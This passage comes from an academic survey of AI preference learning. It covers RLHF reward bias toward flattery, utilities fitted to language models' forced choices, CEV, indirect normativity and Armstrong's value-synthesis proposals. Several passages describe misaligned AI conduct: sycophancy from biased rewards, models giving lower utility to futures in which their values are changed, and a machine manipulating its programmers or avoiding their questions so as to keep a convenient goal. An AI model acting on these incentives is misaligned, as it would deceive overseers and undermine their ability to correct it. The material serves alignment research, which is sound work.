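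The size of the change also depends on how often the original model agrees with a particular falsehood. If it almost never does, training has few such answers to make more common. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to the raters. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. To apply it, a developer has to identify false beliefs and assume that raters who reward agreement with them are making a mistake. The comparisons do not show that these raters are mistaken, although many of them would probably say they were if they learned that the answer was false.

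Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses the same kind of training for any flaw in the reward. If the goal is stable and the reward accurate, RLHF never makes the answers worse on average. But suppose the reward is

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is some irrelevant feature that raters reward, and α is the weight on what matters. Polish could be such a feature. Take α = 0.5 and a chatbot with two kinds of answer. Plain ones have q = 0.9 and s = 0, so their reward is 0.45. Polished ones have q = 0.4 and s = 1, so their reward is 0.70. If the chatbot starts with 80% plain answers, 80% of all its answers are acceptable. Training with λ = 1 lowers this to 78%, and training with λ = 0.1 lowers it to 52%. The reward keeps rising throughout.

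Gans also shows that training on an accurate reward has a drawback when people's goals vary. A chatbot trained hard to be brief will rarely write the long explanation that a student needs. Gans suggests keeping the original model and choosing among several of its answers according to the goal at hand. This preserves flexibility, but it takes more computation per question and does not remove the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of N answers also makes flattery more common if flattering answers are over-represented among the top scores.

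### Preferences as evidence about a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these methods are based on a wrong description of what raters provide. Developers usually ask raters which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, and rarely ask what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the replies "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, and argue that a reward model trained on them approximates a standard for assistants rather than any person's utility function.

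They accept such models for limited tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single number can represent their preferences well enough. Over a whole life, however, people face some options they cannot rank, and a single number cannot represent that. Their preferences also change, and not always because they have learned something. A reward model does not show which of a person's past, present and future preferences an assistant should serve.

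Like *Full-Stack Alignment*, they also object that a preference doesn't show the reasons behind it. If one rater chooses an answer because it is honest and another chooses the same answer because it is short, they will disagree when the honest answer is the longer one.

The difference between a preference and a standard also affects how a developer should combine the ratings. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. Counting these votes equally might measure enjoyment fairly, but it is a poor way to decide whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most raters do not notice antisemitic tropes, a majority vote will not mark them as harmful. A developer could give more weight to the ratings of people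 whom such content harms, who also tend to know more about its effects.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people it affects. Such an assistant would not presume to know the user's values or decide hard choices for them. It would leave room for their values to change, and might refuse to harm others. The researchers would still collect preferences, but treat them as "information as to what we truly care about". An assistant also has to learn what each user wants, which is a separate task from learning how to help.

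Comparisons are worth keeping as evidence because raters can recognise a bad answer that no written rule covers, which was the original argument for learning values instead of writing them down. But defining the target as a standard such as honesty, rather than as what raters like, does not make the ratings more accurate. The same people supply them, the same formula combines them, and raters can still mistake a flattering answer for a helpful one. The definition does affect how a developer should treat a known bias. A high score for a pleasant falsehood may be correct if the reward model is supposed to measure what raters like, but it is wrong if the model is supposed to measure honesty, and the developer then has a reason to overrule the raters.

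Developers can overrule people's comparisons by writing down the principles that answers should follow. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of such principles, then trains on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome this because people can discuss and change principles that are explicit. But in 2024 they doubted that language models could reliably apply principles to questions far from past human experience.

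People also disagree about how to apply principles. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which raters were told to prefer helpful, harmless and honest answers, but had considerable discretion in interpreting those instructions and often disagreed. A principle against endorsing false beliefs would settle most cases of flattery, but a principle of being helpful would not settle whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, because high-income and low-income students would each say their preferred answer was the helpful one.

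## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

A chatbot's answers are behaviour too, so an observer can fit a utility function to them and compare it with what people value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that the larger ones have coherent values of their own, including some that their developers would not want. This conclusion combines three claims: that the models' choices are coherent, that a utility function fits those choices, and that the models value outcomes as the function ranks them. The evidence is much stronger for the first two than for the third.

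### Fitting the function

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the language model two descriptions at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the descriptions in each order.

They then fitted a random utility model, in which each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

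P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model used in chatbot training, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise. The researchers fitted it to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs and tested it on pairs they had held back.

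Larger models answered more decisively and had fewer circular preferences, which occurred in less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest. The fitted function predicted the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 92.0% of the held-back pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge.

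The 92% is evidence of coherence, at least among questions of this form, because a function that only listed past choices could not predict new ones. The models had to choose, so their decisive answers are weaker evidence of completeness, which Mazeika and colleagues take them to indicate.

### Lotteries and delays

To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to judge the likelihood of an event such as an election result.

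A small average gap does not establish that a model obeys the independence axiom. In the earlier example, Buchak's cautious person makes the Allais choices, which violate the axiom, yet the values this person puts on the four lotteries differ from the lotteries' expected utilities by only 0.09 on average. An experimenter would have to look at pairs of choices that share an outcome to detect such a violation.

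Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. The larger models' answers fitted hyperbolic discounting better than exponential discounting. A model that discounts hyperbolically might change its choice as the date approached, as Alice did at the donut shop, so a function fitted to its answers today might not fit its answers next year.

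### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most widely discussed results concern exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N units of X) = a ln(N) + b

and calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as one unit of another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Nigerian lives ranked highest of the eleven nationalities and American lives lowest. The model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

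These rates can make a weak preference look extreme. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((difference in b) / a). Suppose a is 0.1 and the b for Japan is 0.23 higher than for the United States. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but with variances of 0.5 the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time, and ten American lives over one American life equally often. The large rate would then come mostly from how little the number of lives affects the model's choices.

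The prompt also doesn't describe an exchange. Models are asked which state of the world is preferable, without being told that choosing one outcome prevents the other. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that each model may assume a different starting point. If a model assumes that cancer has already been cured, news of a cure adds little.

Models other than GPT-4o also rank people unequally. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* summarises a later rerun with newer models, in which only one model was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven more recent models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an essay about that study, reports that these models also ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa well above western Europeans,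 and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after pages of computer code. The order of the options mattered more. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000.

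The researchers interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, so they average its answers over the two orders, which gives a 50% preference. Averaging improved the fit for many models, so the interpretation is reasonable. But it is an assumption about how preferences produce answers, much like the assumptions about people in value learning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which an indifferent model should give each label half the probability, so "always A" would count as a violation.

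Allowing a neutral answer had a much larger effect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from each of two countries, using the countries from the exchange-rate experiment. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without it, a ranking of countries reappeared. Perhaps the model is indifferent and the forced choice creates the ranking, or perhaps training has taught it to give the neutral answer when it can. The answers alone are not enough to tell which format to trust.

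*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, and for none when writing a news article.

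The relative size of the utilities was even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, so an outcome worth twice as much as another in a news article might be worth nearly five times as much in a Reddit post. These ratios compare utilities measured from "no change", not numbers of lives, so they don't directly test the ten-to-one figure. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the models' preferences change or only their guesses about what the user wants. For example, a model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would choose.

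### Better versions of the same outcome

A coherent chooser who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) with 100 "value ladders", each containing seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. Models chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. In 59.5% of cases, averaged over 16 model configurations, the rate at which a model chose the ladder outcome never fell as the outcome improved. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could recognise the improvements.

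Many individual sequences contained reversals, but position on the ladder still helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of the ladders. A utility function can therefore fit well even when no single ranking explains all the choices.

The score is a rough measure. A sequence fails if the rate at which the model chooses the outcome dips from 50% to 48% at one step, but passes if the model rejects all seven versions every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices against the alternatives barely changed on average as the outcomes improved, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to those improvements.

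In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest, not the largest. All three models scored higher when they reasoned before answering, with the largest rising from 41.3% to 58.6%. Similarly, Benjamin and colleagues' students became more consistent when they reconsidered. But GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned.

### From choosing to acting

If a model values an outcome, we might expect this to affect more than its answers to questions about that outcome. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, though these answers are still statements of preference.

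*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. These preferences almost perfectly predicted which recipients the models advised users to support (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. When the researchers told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required a series of actions.

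Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better when a high-utility outcome is at stake. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models did have room to improve, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to do their best.

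This is good evidence that the utilities fitted to forced choices do not work as incentives for writing. It is weaker evidence that the models value nothing, since a conscientious doctor treats every patient equally well while caring more about some of them. In three of the four sets of outcomes, both prizes saved lives, so the models may have had little reason to put less effort into either. Consequences can affect the work, because when the prize funded something harmful, judges preferred the result to work done with no stated prize only 40.5% of the time.

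The gap matters for safety because some of the fitted preferences would be dangerous if models acted on them. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. The researchers note that this does not mean current models resist such changes.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) infer a model's preferences from practical decisions. They ask the model for its probabilities and its decision, then infer the utilities that best explain the decision. If a model puts the chance of a disease at 20% and recommends treatment, it treats a missed case as more than four times as bad as needless treatment. This method separates beliefs from utilities, which is often impossible from choices alone, but it works only if the model decides using the probabilities it reports.

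Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple predictors, called linear probes, to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and these worked well in larger models. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that if a model happens to prefer mathematical tasks, a probe might only detect that a task is mathematical. A better test is to change the context so that the preference changes, and check whether the probe's output changes with it.

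### Simulated citizens and real people

Models can make similar choices to people without weighing things in the same way. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that describing a purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one made models choose the premium product about three and a half times as often. Paying by gift card instead of from a bank account raised the rate by only 36%, though similar changes have substantial effects on people.

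In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could achieve this by always picking the majority's choice. If 70% of people prefer the first life, such a model agrees with 70% of people, while two people picked at random agree 58% of the time. The model would be a useful guide to common preferences but wrong about everyone in the minority.

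Mazeika and colleagues relied on a similar ability when they tried to replace a model's utilities with more acceptable ones. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. For each question, the model played six citizens with ages, jobs, incomes and other details drawn from US census data, and each citizen voted. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 questions so that its probability of choosing each outcome matched that outcome's share of the votes.

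On 2,550 new forced-choice questions, the trained model agreed with the simulated majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before training. Its policy preferences also moved away from the cluster that contained most of the other models. On open questions, however, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, so most of its open answers still did not follow the fitted function.

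The citizens in the experiment were simulated, and Mazeika and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Each simulated citizen received a profile and a question and then voted, without first hearing evidence and arguing as members of real assemblies do. Even if the votes matched the public's exactly, the model would have learned people's first answers, which discussion might change.

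## Coherent extrapolated volition and other targets defined by reflection

If people would take back their first answers after discussion, a machine that acts on those answers has the wrong target. Several proposals therefore aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best known, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

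To extrapolate someone's volition, a machine would study the person's mind and work out what a changed version of that person would choose. Yudkowsky lists four changes.

- The person knows more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- The person thinks faster or better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week of thought.
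- The person is more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, he believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and that belief would grow stronger over the years. His volition does not include the murder.
- The person has grown up further in the company of others, since people form their values partly by talking and arguing.

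The results can be unclear in three ways. "Spread" means that the machine cannot predict what the changed person would want. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict each other. For example, they might refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and gives no formula for them.

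"Coherence" is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement from others. A firm, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing about something specific. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to make people eat cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes.

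Yudkowsky's proposal depends on the hypothesis that people's values would converge on reflection, at least in part. He does not claim that people already have a utility function, and writes that "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions". If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

The first version of the procedure also need not be right in every detail, because its main purpose is to work out what people would want to replace it with. But it has to be good enough to do that, and Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting versions might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards.

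Yudkowsky also warns that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should not overrule him in the name of his volition. A machine that extrapolates over long distances would do something similar. The higher standard for positive action only partly answers this worry, because a veto can also take away something a person wants.

### Christiano's indirect normativity

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a target precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would determine it. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function U(w), defined as how good a person would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

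Christiano's definition begins with measurements of a real person's brain and a search for a mathematical model that explains them. The definition then places this model in a simulated environment with an unlimited computer. The simulated person can think for as long as they like, make copies of themselves and create other people to consult. They can also simulate the outside world and see what the AI does there. Finally, they output a number, and the AI's goal is to maximize that number.

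Nobody has to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "let n be the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is precise even though nobody could count those primes. An AI could still have sensible beliefs about the simulation's result, for instance that a decent person with that much time to think would give a low number to a world full of torture.

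Readers of the proposal raised several difficulties in the discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*. One imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would still pick out the same utility function, because it could first search all possible data for a match. But an AI that could not break the code would learn nothing from the definition about whether torture is bad, so an exact definition can still give a machine no guidance.

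Other readers worried that the simulated person, alone with unlimited power, might put off the task forever, that their values might drift, or that small early decisions about their surroundings could change everything that followed. Christiano replied that the person could create a pleasant environment and a community to work with. He also granted that discovering they were in a hypothetical situation could change the person's values, and said he would probably think differently about how much hypothetical people matter if he found out that he was one.

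Christiano thought the definition was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not, however, consider it an adequate way to control AI.

A later version relies less on an isolated, simulated thinker. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to make an AI report what it knows, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. Even if that worked, the simplest form of the method would not cover questions about how good an action's consequences are, as *How is ARC planning to use ELK* explains. The later version therefore defines utility through people living under the AI's protection in futures it could bring about. Each can say what they want or leave the question to a later, wiser person.

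These people would be much more like us, so an AI could predict their judgements more easily. But a person far down the chain might realise that an early step was a mistake and keep quiet about it, because without that step they would not exist.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 plan starts with partial preferences that people already have. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring.

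In a partial preference, a person compares two situations that differ in one respect within their own mental model. Examples are "I'd rather be rich than poor" and "I don't want to walk down that alley, in case someone mugs me". Each has a weight that reflects its strength. The machine would find more of them by working out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions, chosen so that asking them would hardly change what the person thinks.

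Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption. The machine also has to identify which brain activity represents "rich" or "alley".

The machine then generalises the partial preferences to new situations and adds them up by weight. Before it adds them up, preferences about preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, can change the weights. Suppose someone's wish to look at their phone in bed has a weight of 5 and their wish to be rested has a weight of 4. The wish for the phone outweighs the wish for rest. If they also wish they cared less about the phone, and that wish has a weight of 3, it lowers the phone's weight to 2, and rest outweighs the phone. If that wish has a weight of only 0.5, the phone still outweighs rest, 4.5 to 4.

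*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot has some odd preferences about objects on the conveyor belt, but these are removed by its meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. When a purple object with twenty faces arrives, its colour fits neither category. The robot associates sharp edges with cubes, so it treats the object as closer to a cube. A robot with the same preferences about cubes and eggs but different associations could treat the object as an egg.

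Armstrong intends the resulting utility function to be an adequate summary of preferences that are incomplete and contradictory, and does not claim that the person had it all along. He prefers a utility function because it is more likely to stay the same when an agent can modify itself. There are many ways to weight and combine the preferences. Armstrong hopes that all of them would avoid disaster, partly because "don't kill everyone" is itself a strong preference that the sum would include. He gave the plan at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI.

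The finished function could still differ from what the person says they want. In a discussion of the plan, Armstrong suggested that if the function were safe enough, we might want the AI to shift the person's preferences subtly towards it, because people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what their true preferences are. That would remove the person's objections, which might be the best evidence that the synthesis had gone wrong.

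### Ideal advisors and their critics

Philosophers had proposed similar standards for a good life long before anyone applied them to AI. According to ideal-advisor theories, something is good for a person if a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want it for them. In 1986, Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he does not want them.

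David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single advisor could know what every possible life is like. Some lives can be fully understood only by living them, and some depend on not knowing about the alternatives. An advisor who has lived in many other ways cannot experience a sheltered religious community as its members do. If the advisor tries the lives one after another, memories of earlier lives affect later ones. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, the memories may not form a single point of view from which to compare the lives. Sobel also suggested that an advisor so superior to the actual person might see that person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and think that death would be better.

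Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that taking in as much information as an idealized advisor has would change a person's character as well as their knowledge. A shy person, for example, would need different capacities to appreciate what an outgoing life feels like. The original person may therefore have no reason to accept the resulting advisor's reactions. A dehydrated person can easily see why they should trust an advisor who knows one more fact about dehydration, but it is much less clear why they should trust one who has lived a million lives.

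### Choosing a way to reflect

Carlsmith, a philosopher who finds the idealising view attractive, extends these worries to the choice of how to reflect. Reflection can proceed in many ways, which may lead to different conclusions. If there were independent facts about what is valuable, we could judge each way by how reliably it led us to them. On the idealising view, however, the outcome of reflection is what makes something valuable for a person, so we have nothing else to check that outcome against.

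Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no human could grasp, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith assumes that he would agree if he became this being. But he would also agree with a brainwasher's values if the brainwashing worked, so his later agreement does not show which change was an improvement.

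More ordinary cases raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or logical errors, but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to them might see the book as a kind of brainwashing now and as a revelation after reading it. Full information about the book does not determine which view they should take.

There are three obvious places to look for a standard, and Carlsmith finds problems with each.

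- The standard could be independent of what the person thinks, such as full information. But facts alone do not say how to settle a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake, or how much weight to give to a simple principle that clashes with an intuition.
- The standard could be whatever way of reflecting the person now endorses. But people are often as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, and their present view of how to reflect could be a mistake too.
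- The standard could be whatever way of reflecting the person would endorse after reflecting well. This is circular, and a bad procedure can pass the test by producing someone who approves of it.

The order in which a person hears two arguments could matter, as a small model illustrates. Let x be the weight the person gives to strangers compared with their own family, where 0 means that only family counts and 1 means that strangers count just as much. The person starts at 0.5. Argument A is that a stranger's pain is as bad as anyone else's. It moves the person halfway from their current position to 1, but has no effect on anyone below 0.5, who finds it cold. Argument B is that love creates special duties. It moves the person halfway to 0, but has no effect on anyone above 0.5, who finds it self-serving.

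| Order | After the first argument | After the second | After hearing both many more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.75 | 0.75 | Close to 1 |
| B, then A | 0.25 | 0.25 | Close to 0 |

Both versions of the person have heard the same arguments, and both are content with the views they reached. More reflection moves those views further apart. The order of the arguments would not matter if each had the same effect whatever the person already thought. If A always added 0.3 and B always subtracted 0.2, the person would end at 0.6 either way.

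We do not know which model is closer to real moral reflection. Humphrey and Kruse's subjects each read only one argument about Allais's lotteries, so their experiment did not test whether the order of arguments matters.

A machine could average the two endpoints and use 0.5, but neither fully reflective version of the person would choose that weight. It could also toss a coin, hold a vote among many simulated versions, or give priority to the version that changed least. Each of these is a further choice about whose reflection counts, and the person's values do not determine that choice.

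### Whether convergence is needed

One reply to Carlsmith is that the endpoints of reflection may converge. The order in which people hear arguments might matter less as they hear more of them, or everyone who really understood a situation might react to it in the same way. Nobody has let people reflect for long enough to find out.

Some people think we should bet that reflection will converge, even though it might not. If it converges, we gain by following it, and if it doesn't, every endpoint is equally good and we lose nothing. This argument works for someone with few settled views, but someone with firm convictions could lose a great deal by giving them up for the arbitrary result of one procedure among many.

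A better reply is that partial agreement may be enough. Hardly any plausible reflective version of a person would want to torture cats or spend their life eating as many bricks as possible. A machine could treat those outcomes as mistakes without knowing which endpoint is right. In the model with strangers and family, it could also reject any plan that was worse for both. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. But a utility function has to rank every pair of outcomes, including those on which the endpoints disagree. Partial agreement therefore sets some limits on what a machine may do but leaves much of the function undefined.

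Carlsmith answers that people partly create their values by choosing. A friend of his was upset to think that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to reject that self, because what we would become under certain conditions is only one more fact to respond to. We can consult many possible versions of ourselves as advisers without obeying any of them. A person can go on making such choices throughout life, but a designer who gives a machine a fixed target makes some of them in advance for other people.

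### The rational agent inside the person

Economists face a similar problem when they advise governments. They used to assume that people have stable preferences and are better off when those preferences are satisfied. When experiments showed that choices depend on irrelevant details, many economists began to treat such choices as mistakes and tried to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification and argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose faults stop the agent from getting what it wants.

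Suppose someone takes cake when the cake is at the front of a canteen counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They know how both taste and how both affect their health, and they have made no error of fact or logic that better reasoning would correct. An economist might try to find their real preference by asking what they would choose if they reasoned perfectly, but the person may have no preference beyond wanting cake in one setting and fruit in the other.

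The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed parts of this criticism, including the claim that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply, "On the Econ within" (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference could then be one that belongs to a coherent set of attitudes, without anyone having to imagine a perfect reasoner inside the person.

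This answers the psychological objection, but a person's attitudes can usually be made coherent in more than one way. The canteen customer could settle on cake or on fruit, so something other than coherence has to determine which attitude to keep.

This criticism applies most strongly to AI proposals that look for an existing utility function beneath people's errors. It applies less to Yudkowsky and Armstrong because they expect to construct something from inconsistent material, but they still need to tell an improvement from a distortion. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* describes another formal proposal, which defines a brain's rational utility function as the one it would reach by making better decisions while "avoiding unrelated distortions of value". A reader asked how anyone could measure how much distortion there was or how unrelated it was, the same question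 the canteen customer raises.

### A learner with a reason to steer reflection

If the result depends on how people reflect, a machine that takes part in the process may be able to influence its own goal. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how it might do so. Without lying, the machine could question the people most likely to give a convenient answer, ask when they are tired, or choose hypothetical cases that lead them in one direction.

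In Armstrong's example, a machine considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 if producing it is right. It can also ask its programmers first. The table gives the expected value of asking and not asking under three conditions.

| How the machine evaluates its options | Ask | Don't ask |
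|---|---|---|
| It judges its future actions by its present, undecided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges them by the values it will have learned, and either answer is equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| It does the same, but already knows that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the machine expects that if it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. That is an average of two items, but the machine gives each only half its value because it is still undecided, so asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 1.5 at half value each. In the second row, the machine gives full value to whatever it will have learned is right, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. This reasoning makes asking worthwhile in Dewey's formula.

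The third row shows that Dewey's kind of reasoning is not enough. The machine can predict that the programmers will say "cake", but it does not count their answer as evidence until it hears it. If it doesn't ask, it keeps a 50% probability that killing is right, and because killing is easier than baking, it expects to do better by not asking. If baking had been easier, it would have asked, and might have gone to great lengths to get the answer.

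Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action change the average probability the machine expects to assign to any utility function. An ordinary learner follows a similar rule about facts. If you know that tomorrow's forecast will convince you it's going to rain, you should be convinced already. Likewise, a machine that knows its programmers will say "cake" should already value cake.

Even this leaves a gap. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing and one of the other but doesn't yet know which is easier, and suppose that its programmers would tell it that the harder one is right. On average, asking leaves cake and death equally likely, so it satisfies the rule. But the machine would lose by asking, because it would have to make one of the right thing instead of three of something with a 50% chance of being right. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact h as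 well:

average of P(u is right | h) after action a = P(u is right | h) now.

For example, given that killing is easier, the machine must already conclude that killing is wrong, so it has nothing to gain by avoiding the question.

The rule also applies to the person who is weighing strangers against family. Suppose a machine can achieve a utility of 3 if the person ends up caring equally about strangers, but only 1 if the person ends up caring only about family. If its goal is whatever the person ends up wanting, it will present argument A first. If its goal is instead what the person would have ended up wanting had a fair coin decided the order, it can't change that goal by choosing the order, so it has no reason to steer the person. But a coin then determines the person's values, so removing the incentive to manipulate does not settle which endpoint is right.

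Armstrong does not know how to build an agent that satisfies the full condition, and suspects that it may be too strict. He offers a simpler design in which the agent pursues one utility function, u, until an approved signal makes it switch to another, v. At the switch, the agent receives a fixed adjustment that offsets any expected gain or loss, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. For example, if it expects to achieve 10 by keeping u and only 4 under v, the adjustment is +6.

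Such an agent does not resist correction, but it does not care about its future values either. It would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. It also has no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its values. Armstrong says that getting the agent to arrive at good values is a separate and much bigger problem.

### Trials of guided reflection

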